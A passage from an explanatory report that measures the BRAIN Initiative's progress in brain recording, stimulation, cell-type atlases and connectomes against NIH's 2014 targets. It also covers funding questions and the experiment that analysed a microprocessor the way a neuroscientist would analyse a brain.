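
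| Volume filmed | Neurons | Samples per second | Neurons per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 0.5 mm | 70,275 | 6.7 | 35,000 |
| 3 × 5 × 0.5 mm | 207,030 | 4.7 | 28,000 |
| 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 mm | 1,065,289 | 2.2 | 66,000 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, is a reason for some caution about the neuron counts. The software found more than twice as many neurons per cubic millimetre in the largest recording as in the next largest. The smallest recording used wider gaps between measurements than a close-up would, and the mice may have differed in how many of their neurons carried the indicator. The counts clearly depend on more than the volume filmed, so despite their seven digits they are better read as estimates.

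Even so, the largest recording meets the lower end of the target for 2025 four years early. The upper end, ten million neurons, would be hard to reach with the same method. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*, a status report on optical methods, notes that only the time the fluorescence takes to fade limits the method's speed, so the microscope has little idle time left. Scanning ten times as many neurons at the same spacing would take ten times as long, so the microscope would return to each one about every four and a half seconds. The calcium signal from a short burst of spikes would often have faded by then. The method also reaches only about 0.6 millimetres below the surface of the brain, so it cannot record from the deepest cortex or anything beneath it.

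The earlier target, for 10,000 to 100,000 neurons, also required instruments suitable for wide use. Researchers who split laser beams had imaged about 12,000 neurons before light beads microscopy, according to The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain*, so the number was within reach at about the right time. It is less clear whether an ordinary laboratory could install a light beads microscope. Demas and colleagues added their mirrors to a microscope sold by Thorlabs, but they had to remove some of its parts, upgrade its electronics and use a custom laser. *Light Beads Microscopy*, a page from MBF Bioscience, whose software controls the microscope, describes plans to shrink the hardware and adapt it to other microscopes. Those plans suggest that the original was neither small nor easy to copy. The number of laboratories that have published with the method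 would be better evidence of its suitability for wide use than the record number of neurons imaged.

### Seeing single spikes

The calcium indicator that Demas and colleagues used takes about 200 milliseconds to brighten and 550 to fade, so researchers could not time single spikes with it even if they had a faster microscope. Timing single spikes requires voltage imaging at about 1,000 images a second.

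At 1,000 images a second, scanning from point to point becomes a serious limitation. Light beads microscopy takes 141 million measurements a second, which would allow 141,000 per image. The million-neuron recording used about 36 measurements per neuron, so each image would cover fewer than 4,000 neurons, even if the mirrors could move that fast. Each neuron would also have to emit enough light in a millisecond to reveal a brief change in voltage.

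Camera-based methods avoid the scanning. In light-sheet microscopy, a thin sheet of light enters from the side and a camera photographs the illuminated plane all at once. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) reviews its use with voltage indicators in young zebrafish. The fish are too small for electrode arrays, so this is the only practical way to record spikes from many of their neurons together. Because the fish are transparent, it works throughout the brain and spinal cord. The working group asked for reliable detection of spikes "in neural populations in vivo" without naming a species, so recordings in zebrafish satisfy the wording.

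The later target was harder because it required millisecond imaging of volumes in animals that are not transparent. One candidate is light-field microscopy, which records the direction of incoming light as well as its position, so that software can reconstruct a whole volume from one camera exposure. In July 2026, Zhao, Park and Gao wrote in *Snapshot 3D at the speed frontier* that recent work had brought voltage imaging of volumes at about 1,000 images a second "within reach". The phrase suggests that the method was not yet routine, although the programme's ten years had ended in September 2025. Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging light-field microscopes by sharpness, since the microscopes' advantage is speed.

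### Controlling chosen neurons

Recording and stimulation tools both had numerical targets, but the stimulation targets rose much faster. The working group expected researchers to control 100 neurons independently in year 6, 1,000 in year 7 and 10,000 in year 8. A million was an "ambitious goal", which the same tenfold yearly increase would have reached in year 10.

Ordinary optogenetics does not provide this kind of control. Jun and colleagues, for example, recorded with a Neuropixels probe while shining light on the visual cortex of mice whose fast-spiking inhibitory cells carried a light-sensitive channel. The light produced a false voltage on the contacts, which they removed by subtracting the median signal across all the recording channels. This was useful progress towards another 2014 target, tools that record and stimulate together. But the light switched on all the light-sensitive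 inhibitory cells it reached, so they could not choose among them.

Patterned stimulation lets experimenters choose which individual neurons to activate. An optical device splits a laser beam into many small spots and steers each one onto a selected neuron. An experimenter can film a mouse's cortex, find the 30 neurons that respond to a vertical line, activate those 30 without showing the mouse anything, and see whether the mouse behaves as though the line were there. This is a far stronger test of a circuit than activating a whole cell type.

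The working group warned that laser power would soon limit the number of neurons that experimenters could stimulate. If each neuron needs five milliwatts, stimulating a hundred at once would take half a watt. That is slightly more than the maximum of 450 milliwatts that Demas and colleagues used for imaging, and they had to check the tissue afterwards for heat damage. Ten thousand neurons would need 50 watts. Experimenters can activate small groups in quick succession, but then they cannot make all the neurons spike at the same instant. Progress could therefore be real and still fall well short of a tenfold increase every year. Ngai credits the programme with a larger collection of light-sensitive proteins and of sensors for chemical signals, which such experiments need, but he does not say how many neurons anyone can control separately.

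### MRI and implants for people

Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It needs no surgery, but it averages over every neuron in a voxel, the smallest block of tissue in the image. In 2014, according to NIH's working group, advanced 3-tesla scanners produced voxels of about 8 cubic millimetres in scans of the resting brain. The target of 0.1 cubic millimetre, a cube 0.46 millimetres wide, would let researchers distinguish layers and columns of the cortex.

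A voxel 80 times smaller gives a signal roughly 80 times weaker. Averaging repeated scans reduces noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so recovering the loss by averaging alone would take about 6,400 scans. Stronger magnets and better detectors provide more signal in each scan, which is why high-field scanners, at 7 tesla and above, are the main route to smaller voxels.

The working group gave inconsistent dates for this target. Its mapping chapter called for voxels of 0.3 to 0.4 cubic millimetre in years 1 to 5 and less than 0.1 in years 6 to 10, but its recording chapter called for about 0.1 in years 1 to 5, so a scanner could meet one chapter's schedule and miss the other's by years. The group noted that some forms of functional MRI could already reach the scale of cortical columns, but needed long scans. To meet the target, a scanner therefore has to produce small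 voxels across the entire brain in a session that a volunteer can tolerate.

The "brain button" was the most ambitious device in the plan. This implant would record from and stimulate large numbers of neurons, with no wires through the skull. Two kinds of device now perform parts of that job. A speech prosthesis records brain activity while a paralysed person tries to talk, and software trained on that person's attempted speech converts the activity into words. Adaptive deep brain stimulation uses an implanted electrode to treat disorders such as depression. Older stimulators deliver pulses on a fixed schedule, but an adaptive one measures brain activity that tracks the patient's symptoms and adjusts the pulses in response.

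Ngai calls such results "proof-of-principle demonstrations" and says larger trials still have to confirm them. In Neuroscience Quarterly's *BRAIN Initiative Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary*, he described the speech prostheses as "spectacular albeit very early successes". Speech prostheses and adaptive stimulators can both help patients without meeting the brain button's full description. A speech prosthesis can work without stimulating anything, and a stimulator can adapt to a slow signal averaged over many thousands of cells.

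Cost is another obstacle. The working group estimated that developing a single device for human use into an approved commercial product could cost $100 million to $200 million. NIH's entire BRAIN budget in fiscal 2023, its largest before the cuts, was $680 million, according to Neuroscience Quarterly. The programme could pay for early trials, but companies would have to finance most of the work of getting a device to patients.

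### Who paid for the tools

Charities, not NIH, paid for the first Neuropixels probe. HHMI says the project dates to 2013 and received $5.5 million from HHMI itself, the Allen Institute, and two British charities, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. All but Gatsby gave several million dollars more for testing and refinement. Jun and colleagues say the four charities "fully funded this work", although some of the researchers also had fellowships or grants from other bodies, including the European Union.

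The formal Neuropixels agreement dates from the middle of 2013, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuropixels silicon probes*. This was a few months after Obama's announcement, about a year before NIH's working group published its plan, and before NIH's first awards. The target for silicon probes therefore described something engineers were already building. The working group asked for filtering, amplification, multiplexing (sending many signals along a shared line) and digitisation on the probe, and Jun and colleagues list the same four functions. Whether or not the planners knew about the project, the target succeeded at least partly because it was a good forecast, so its success is weak evidence that setting it changed what anyone built.

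European public money also contributed. The Belgian research centre imec designed and manufactured the probes, which eeNews Europe's *Single neural probe packs more “Neuropixels”, records multiple brain regions* describes as a step up from NeuroSeeker, a European Union project that included imec.

The Initiative might still have helped Neuropixels in several ways. HHMI and the Allen Institute were among its private partners at the White House launch, so Neuropixels can be counted as one of its products if the Initiative is taken to include those partners. The campaign for a Brain Activity Map had also been under way since 2011, and may have made the charities keener to invest. Jun and colleagues cite both the 2012 paper that proposed the map and NIH's 2014 plan, which shows that the developers knew of the plans by 2017, but not that the plans influenced a project that began in 2013.

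NIH may have contributed more after the Neuropixels probes went on sale. Ngai credits the Initiative with supporting the "development and application" of new tools, and lists high-density electrodes among the results. For the first Neuropixels probe, "application" is easier to defend. Grants for experiments could have allowed laboratories to buy probes, and HHMI expected that continued demand might lead imec to produce more. Gatsby's description of who paid covers only the first version, so the funding of later models has to be checked separately.

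The case is stronger evidence for planned spending on tools than for NIH's role. According to HHMI, the funders pooled their money because the probe needed millions of dollars and manufacturing facilities that no university had. If the additional contributions came to $5 million, the total was about 1.5 per cent of NIH's BRAIN budget for 2023 alone. This comparison does not show that the federal programme was wasteful, because most tool projects fail or produce something less useful, and the best one will look cheap when it is picked out afterwards.

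The funding record for light beads microscopy is less complete. NIH's public archive holds a manuscript of the paper, which usually means that NIH supported some of the work, but the deposit does not show whether that support included a BRAIN award. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the project at Rockefeller University, doubted that equipment had been the obstacle. He said in an article carried by SciTechDaily that the microscope and laser technology had existed five years earlier and that "it would have been possible" then, but "no one thought of it." A funder cannot order an idea like this, but paying optical physicists to work on neuroscience for years makes it more likely. Vaziri's remark is therefore consistent with funding having had a large effect or no effect.

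Ngai claims that the Initiative supported many human devices "either directly or during their earlier, formative stages". Support during the formative stages is hard to check, because a grant for an early electrode, a decoding method or a young researcher's training could each count, and most successful devices built on dozens of such contributions with different funders. Ngai also told Neuroscience Quarterly that researchers had previously been limited to "a handful of neurons at a time". This overstates the decade's improvement, since NIH's own working group had put the usual number in 2014 at tens to hundreds.

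Without the programme, Congress might have spent nothing extra on neuroscience, or NIH might have given the same money to the same laboratories as ordinary grants. The charities might have invested more to fill the gap, or less if the publicity had never reached them. The dates make it fairly likely that the first Neuropixels probe would have existed in all of these cases, but they do not show how many laboratories would have been able to use it.

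NIH could better judge whether BRAIN grants led to new instruments by comparing tool projects that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed. The grants probably mattered if most of the unsuccessful teams' instruments never appeared, but made little difference if those teams usually built them anyway, with other money and at about the same time. The comparison would measure the effect of one more grant, not of the whole Initiative, because teams that missed out could still use the probes, proteins and software that the programme had helped to spread.

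## Cell types and wiring maps compared with the 2014 targets

A recording of ten thousand neurons is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows what types of neuron they are and how they connect. NIH's working group set targets for identifying cell types and mapping connections by 2020 and 2025, as it did for recording. Researchers finished a first catalogue of the mouse brain's cell types well ahead of schedule. Wiring maps have also become much larger, but they still take more human labour than the working group hoped.

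| Target | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-draft census of cell types in all major regions of the mouse brain | 2025 | Two whole-brain atlases, December 2023 | Met early, for gene activity and location |
| Census of selected brain regions in non-human primates | 2025 | 18 regions of the marmoset brain | Met, with partial sampling |
| Genetic access to at least 200 cell types in the mouse | 2025 | Nine papers on access tools in 2025, with no overall count | Open |
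| Segmentation of electron-microscope images 100 to 1,000 times faster | 2020 | About 33 person-years of correction for a fly's brain (2024) | Large gain, probably short of the target |
| Wiring of an animal whose activity and behaviour researchers have already recorded, such as a zebrafish | 2020 | A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | Late, and only part of a brain |

### Turning tissue into a list of cell types

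NIH launched the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network in 2017 and planned to spend $250 million on it over five years. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative: Advancing neurotechnologies, integrating disciplines* (2018), Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, who all worked at NIH, called it the Initiative's largest single project to date. The network's laboratories agreed to use common standards and methods to classify the cells of mouse, monkey and human brains.

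Their main method was single-cell RNA sequencing. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but each cell copies only the ones it uses into RNA. Counting a cell's RNA molecules therefore shows which genes are active. Researchers loosen a piece of tissue with an enzyme and trap the cells in separate droplets, where each cell's RNA picks up a chemical tag unique to its droplet. A machine can then read the RNA from thousands of cells together, and the tags show which cell each molecule came from. The result is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Software groups cells with similar rows into clusters, then repeatedly splits the clusters until the remaining differences are too small to justify another split.

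Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, did this for the whole mouse brain. They profiled about 7 million cells from 317 mice, roughly 5 per cent of the number in a single mouse's brain. They threw out about 3 million of these, mainly damaged cells, debris and droplets that had trapped two cells. A droplet with two cells can look like a new cell type halfway between them. The remaining 4 million cells formed 5,322 clusters, which they grouped into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. Neurons made up 98 per cent of the clusters.

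Loosening the tissue destroys the information about where each cell was. To recover it, the researchers used MERFISH, which attaches fluorescent probes to RNA in intact brain slices and photographs the slices over several rounds. Each gene has its own sequence of bright and dark rounds, so a few colours can identify hundreds of genes. The team measured 500 genes in 4.3 million cells, from 59 slices of one male mouse's brain, and assigned each cell to the cluster it matched best. Every subclass had its own pattern of locations. This is good evidence that the larger divisions are real, because the software formed the initial clusters from gene activity alone.

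A second atlas came from Xiaowei Zhuang's laboratory at Harvard. In the preprint *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) reported imaging more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million cells. Zhang and colleagues published the final version on the same day as Yao's atlas. The two atlases are not independent checks on each other, because Yao and colleagues had designed a panel of 1,147 genes for Zhuang's laboratory, choosing those that best separated the clusters in Yao's atlas.

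### Why the number of types depends on the rule

The figure of 5,322 depends on when the software stops splitting. Yao and colleagues kept two clusters apart only if enough genes distinguished them. In most of their data, a gene counted if it was active in at least half the cells of one cluster, its activity differed at least twofold between the clusters, and

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *p*₁ > 0.7

where *p*₁ is the share of cells using the gene in the first cluster and *p*₂ the share in the second. A gene that is active in 80 per cent of the first cluster must therefore be active in fewer than 24 per cent of the second. Each gene could add at most 20 points to a score, and the clusters needed more than 150 points to stay separate, so at least eight genes had to tell them apart.

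A lower threshold produces more types. The researchers lowered it to 80 points for one class of supporting cells and a few mixed clusters of hindbrain neurons, because the standard rule had missed differences visible in the slices. This change, along with some extra cells from regions that the first method had sampled poorly, raised the total from 5,200 to 5,322.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well the clusters held up by setting aside a fifth of the cells at a time and using software to classify them. The software returned a median of 98 per cent of cells to their original subclass and 87 per cent to their original cluster. They acknowledge that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type". Researchers who need reliable categories could use the 338 subclasses, but these might group together neurons that do different things.

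NIH's working group had worried that a census could mistake a cell's temporary state for its type, because the activity of some genes changes over time. Yao and colleagues tested whether time of day caused this problem by collecting 1.1 million cells from mice in the dark phase of their day. The activity of the body's clock genes changed in many cell types, but the dark-phase cells still mixed with the others in all but one subclass, which contained only 22 cells. Time of day therefore had little effect on the classification. The test does not cover slower changes such as learning or illness.

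The working group had also wanted a census that combined gene activity with shape, connections and electrical behaviour. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) write in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* that existing atlases still lacked densities for cell types defined by gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour together, so the team estimated them. These estimates matter to anyone modelling a circuit, because a list of active genes does not show how readily a neuron spikes.

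The working group also asked how finely researchers need to divide cells to understand a given circuit. A catalogue can show that two groups of neurons differ in eight genes and sit in different places, but not whether the difference affects what the circuit does. To find out, an experimenter has to activate each group separately and compare the results.

### The human brain, and who paid for the census

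Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute led the network's study of the adult human brain with the Allen Institute. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, a conference report, describes an analysis of more than 3.3 million cells from over 100 places in three brains. At the coarsest level, the cells fell into 31 "superclusters". The study examined roughly one cell for every 26,000 neurons in a human brain, which is much sparser sampling than in the mouse. Rare types could easily be missing, and three people are too few to show how much the mix of cells varies in the population.

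The study *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled 18 brain regions, mainly in ten young adult monkeys. It describes its coverage of the hypothalamus and brainstem as small and incomplete. In the mouse, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contained the most clusters, so the marmoset census probably has the poorest coverage in the regions with the most cell types. It still meets NIH's target, which required only selected regions.

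The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network has since succeeded the census network and concentrates on human and other primate brains. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2025), a summary of an advisers' meeting, lists the network's atlases among six major sets of publications by BRAIN-funded researchers.

The Initiative deserves more credit for these atlases than for the first Neuropixels probe. NIH organised the network and budgeted for it directly, and Yao and colleagues describe their work as part of it. But the Allen Institute and Howard Hughes were already classifying cell types in 2014, and the working group expected single-cell sequencing to improve over the next few years. Yao and colleagues prepared their cells with commercial kits from 10x Genomics. NIH's money seems to have paid for scale and common standards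 more than for a new instrument. The Allen Institute might well have produced some mouse atlas without it. The human and monkey work is harder to imagine without that money, since the working group had found that private projects concentrated on particular animals and brain structures, leaving a gap, especially in the human brain.

### Reaching the cells in the catalogue

To test a cell type, an experimenter must put an indicator or a light-sensitive channel into that type alone. In mice, researchers usually do this by breeding animals in which a gene typical of the target cells switches on the indicator or channel. This method is slow, and it is impossible in people.

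NIH began three large projects after its second advisory panel reported, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas*. One of them, the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, pays laboratories to develop and distribute tools that reach chosen cell types. Nine papers from the project appeared together in 2025. The NIH BRAIN Initiative singled out the one on CellREADR, which Matthews, Russ and colleagues used in human cortex.

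CellREADR lets researchers produce a useful protein, such as a fluorescent marker, in a chosen type of cell. A cell builds a protein by reading RNA three letters at a time until it reaches a stop signal. Researchers deliver an artificial RNA that contains a sensor with a stop signal inside it, followed by the instructions for the protein. In most cells, reading ends at the stop signal and the protein is never made. The sensor's letters are complementary to an RNA that the target cells make, so in those cells the two strands pair up. An enzyme that edits double-stranded RNA then changes one letter of the stop signal, so the cell reads past it and makes the protein. To target another type of cell, researchers only have to write a new sensor.

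The method works best if the target cells make an RNA that other cells lack, and such RNAs can be hard to find. The gene *Foxp2*, for example, is clearly active in 1,340 of the 5,322 clusters in Yao's atlas, spread over 27 of the 34 classes, so a sensor for its RNA could switch on in a quarter of the clusters. Researchers can target fewer cell types by requiring two RNAs at once, or by injecting the tool into one small region. An injection should help most in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, where Yao and colleagues found that clusters tend to be compact. In the cortex, clusters spread more widely and more of them mix in each area.

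The atlas can also be used to test such tools. A laboratory can sequence the cells that a tool has labelled, then use MapMyCells, software that the Allen Institute released with the atlas, to see which types those cells match. If 90 of 100 labelled cells belong to the intended subclass, the tool is useful for many experiments, although the other ten could cause a misleading result. The NIH BRAIN Initiative does not say how many cell types have a tool that passes this kind of test. A count based on an agreed pass mark would show whether the project had reached the target of 200.

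### Why tracing neurons was so expensive

Cell types do not show which neurons connect to each other. To map those connections, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from slice to slice, a step called segmentation. NIH's working group cited a rough estimate that tracing one cubic millimetre of cortex would take 10,000 person-years and cost more than $100 million. A cubic millimetre is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, so tracing the entire brain would have taken about 5 million person-years. The group thought funding for large wiring maps should depend on substantial progress in segmentation.

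Computers were already tracing neurons in 2014, but not accurately enough to replace people. Even small error rates are damaging because a long branch crosses so many slices. Software that follows a branch correctly from one slice to the next 99.9 per cent of the time has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of following it through 1,000 slices. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, so a small improvement per slice can save most of the human work.

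Machine learning produced improvements of this kind. Researchers train a neural network on images that people have already traced, and it learns to predict where one cell ends and the next begins. Other software then joins the pieces into whole cells. Instead of drawing each neuron, people now proofread the result, finding and correcting places where the software has cut one neuron in two or fused two together. Proofreading now takes most of the human time.

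### The fly connectome

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, October 2024) presents the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The largest earlier map of a complete brain, from a fly larva, had about 3,000 neurons. Researchers at Howard Hughes's Janelia campus had imaged the adult brain several years earlier and released the images publicly. The FlyWire project, based at Princeton, segmented the images by computer and recruited fly laboratories, paid teams and volunteers to proofread the result. FlyWire appears on the NIH BRAIN Initiative's list of publications by researchers it funded, so both the Initiative and Howard Hughes, a charity, contributed to the map.

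FlyWire released the map in stages while people were still correcting it. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analyses an earlier release with 127,978 neurons, in which the regions that process vision were about 80 per cent complete. According to the paper, the missing neurons, mostly light receptors, were unlikely to change its results much.

Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that proofreading took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. How much this improves on the 2014 estimate depends on how the two are compared.

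| Human work needed | 2014 estimate for mammalian cortex | Fly brain, 2024 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per cubic millimetre | 10,000 person-years | about 1,900 person-years | about 5 times |
| Per million synapses | more than 10 person-years | about 0.25 person-years | at least 39 times |

The two answers differ because synapses are much denser in the fly brain, at 7.4 per cubic micrometre, than in mammalian cortex, which has fewer than one. Synapses are probably the fairer measure, since a wiring map records connections. Neither comparison is exact, because fly and mouse neurons differ in shape and the 2014 figure was rough. On this evidence, tracing has become far cheaper, but the improvement may not have reached the hundredfold minimum that the working group wanted by 2020.

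The proofreading is also incomplete. To check accuracy, Dorkenwald and colleagues had people proofread 826 neurons again. The original versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume, on a measure that falls when a neuron lacks a piece or includes a piece of another cell. But most of a fly neuron's incoming synapses sit on thin twigs that take up very little volume. Software found about 130 million synapses in the brain, and only about 42 per cent join two proofread neurons. In most other cases, the receiving twig is still an unattached fragment.

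The software also reports some synapses that do not exist. To remove the resulting false connections, the team counted two neurons as connected only if the map showed at least five synapses between them. Because the map misses so many real synapses, this rule also removes some real connections. If each real synapse had an independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in the map, a pair of neurons with 20 synapses would meet the threshold about 97 per cent of the time, but a pair with 10 would meet it only about 42 per cent of the time. The true figures will differ because one lost twig can remove several synapses at once. Even so, the map is much more reliable for showing that a strong connection exists than for ruling out a weak one.

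NIH's working group did not know how much detailed wiring would vary between individuals. If it varied a lot, a map of one animal would reveal little about others. FlyWire's researchers compared their fly with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that the number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely matched. The main exception was the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. One fly's map is therefore a reasonable guide to other flies of the species, though male and female brains are known to differ. The same may not be true of mammals.

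The fly also shows why cell-type counts are hard to compare. FlyWire's researchers recognise more than 8,400 types, or about one for every 17 neurons. Yao's atlas has 5,205 neuron clusters for the mouse brain's 75 million neurons, or about one for every 14,000. Fly researchers could compare the shapes and connections of individual neurons, while the mouse clusters come from gene activity, so the counts don't show that a fly's brain is more varied than a mouse's.

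### What the fly's wiring can and cannot settle

The wiring map alone can answer some questions. Dorkenwald and colleagues found only 524 neurons that run from the central brain back to the regions that process vision, but half the neurons in those regions receive at least five synapses from them. Feedback can therefore reach a large part of early vision. Nobody knows what most of these feedback neurons do, and their wiring alone will not reveal it.

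A fly also has three simple eyes on top of its head, which detect overall changes in brightness. Biologists had suggested that the fly uses differences in light between them to sense when it is tilting and right itself. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the pathways from these eyes to neurons that carry commands towards the body. They used software that predicts the chemical each neuron releases to identify which connections probably excite and which probably inhibit. The result is a detailed hypothesis about how the fly corrects its balance, which an experimenter could test by silencing one of the neurons and checking whether a tilted fly still rights itself as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers have also built simulations from the connectome that can produce many such predictions.

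Marder's work on lobsters suggests what such a map would miss. A reliable wiring diagram could have eliminated most of the nine circuits that fitted her and Eisen's recordings. But the fly connectome contains only chemical synapses, because the images are not sharp enough to identify electrical ones, and electrical synapses were what had misled Marder and Eisen. The map also does not measure synaptic strength. Dorkenwald and colleagues use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the strength of a connection, but Prinz and colleagues found hundreds of combinations of strengths that gave almost the same rhythm from one wiring diagram.

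### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) measured both wiring and activity in the same mouse, which is the ideal way to connect the two. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the project partly in the hope that cortical circuits would suggest better machine-learning methods. The agency was a federal partner in the BRAIN Initiative, and NIH counts the MICrONS papers among those by BRAIN-funded researchers.

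*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presented the completed data set. The team recorded the mouse's neurons while the mouse watched natural videos, then sliced the same cubic millimetre of brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the recordings cover more than 70,000 excitatory neurons in four visual areas, and the reconstruction from the microscope images contains about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

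The team made the recordings in 14 successive sessions. Each covered about 5,000 neurons on average, so only about one pair in 14 was recorded at the same time. For the other pairs, researchers can't look for the moment-to-moment coordination that the Brain Activity Map's proposers thought so important. They partly worked around this by training a neural network on the recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to any given video. This lets them compare neurons from different sessions as if they had all seen the same video, though the accuracy of the comparison depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

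Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to show that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to form synapses with each other. Earlier experiments had found this tendency within the primary visual area, and the 2025 study found that it holds across layers and across visual areas.

Similar neurons were more likely to connect even when Ding and colleagues accounted for the possibility that they lie closer together and have more chances to do so. The map shows where two neurons' branches pass close to each other without forming a synapse, so the team could compare connected neurons with neurons that had the opportunity to connect but did not. Establishing this required both a recording and a wiring map. But the rule describes an average tendency in one mouse, and does not show what the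 connections contribute to seeing. To learn that, an experimenter would have to disrupt connections between similar neurons and measure the effect on the animal's vision.

MICrONS mapped the amount of tissue that NIH had estimated would take 10,000 person-years, but it does not show how much work the same job would take now. Software traced the whole block, and people corrected only a small share of the neurons, mainly those they needed for particular analyses. An uncorrected tracing can be good enough for locating a cell or measuring its larger branches, but it is much less reliable for showing where a long, thin axon goes.

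### The zebrafish challenge and whole mammalian brains

NIH's working group had proposed a similar experiment on an entire brain. Researchers would watch one zebrafish for at least several hours while recording from as many of its neurons as possible, then reconstruct "many and perhaps all connections" in the same fish. A young zebrafish suited this because its neurons are easy to film and it has fewer of them to trace than an adult fly. If proofreading took half an hour per neuron, as it did for the fly, the whole fish brain would take about 24 person-years.

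The zebrafish experiment was due by 2020 and appears to have missed that date. In 2018, Mott and colleagues reported successful work towards whole-brain wiring maps in flies and zebrafish, but six years later Dorkenwald and colleagues compared their adult fly connectome only with those of a worm and a fly larva. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's August 2025 list includes the fly and the mouse cortex but not the zebrafish. MICrONS meets the wider milestone of mapping an animal after recording from it, since the working group gave the zebrafish only as an example. It came about five years late and covers one part of the brain, so most of the inputs that shape the recorded activity come from neurons outside the map.

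A whole zebrafish would avoid that problem and allow a direct test of how well wiring predicts activity. Researchers could give a team the connectome without the recordings, ask it to predict which neurons respond together, and compare the predictions with the recordings. If the predictions failed, the team could add cell types or measured synaptic strengths and see how much each improved them.

NIH's programme for extending wiring maps to whole mammalian brains is BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS block. Proofreading it would take more than 60,000 person-years if synapses were as dense throughout the brain as in the cortex and each took as long to proofread as in the fly. Even the thousandfold improvement the working group had hoped for would leave 5,000 person-years of work. The programme therefore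 depends on software that makes far fewer mistakes, or on methods that make neurons easier to tell apart.

In people, BRAIN CONNECTS also has to work at a much coarser scale. The NIH BRAIN Initiative says a new high-resolution MRI scanner, designed to produce sharper images in less time, may support the programme's human work. Researchers could use it to compare fibre bundles between living patients, though not to map single synapses.

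## Experiments on whether more data brings understanding

Better instruments lead to explanations only if researchers can use a recording or a wiring map to figure out how a circuit works. They have tested whether they can by analysing a machine whose design they already knew, stimulating nearly every neuron in a worm's head, building models from a fly's wiring, and recording from most parts of the mouse brain during one simple task.

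### A microprocessor with perfect data

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a computer chip like a brain. How the chip works is already known, so they could check each method's results against it. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the circuit under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors. This connectome was accurate enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as three behaviours, and could read the state of every transistor at every moment.

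They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers. It sends the numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, then stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead someone towards this description.

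One of those methods is the lesion experiment, in which a researcher destroys part of a brain and sees what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording forced one of the chip's transistors permanently on and started a game. They counted the transistor as necessary for that game if the chip failed to draw the first frame. They repeated this for every transistor and all three games.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
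|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Breaking any one of 186 transistors stopped only one game. A neuroscientist who found neurons like this might conclude that they were specialised for that game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program might use. For example, a transistor might help an adder carry a one from one column of a sum to the next. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while it loads, breaking the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game, or running the test for another second, could put the same transistor in a different row of the table. Repeating the test would not show that the transistor helped with addition, because each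 repeat would only produce the same blank screen.

Forcing a transistor on is also more like stimulating a neuron continuously than like removing it. Forcing each transistor off might have produced different counts, but the problem with interpreting them would be the same.

The other methods mostly found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond more strongly to certain images. But the five that Jonas and Kording showed had no direct role in setting brightness. Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

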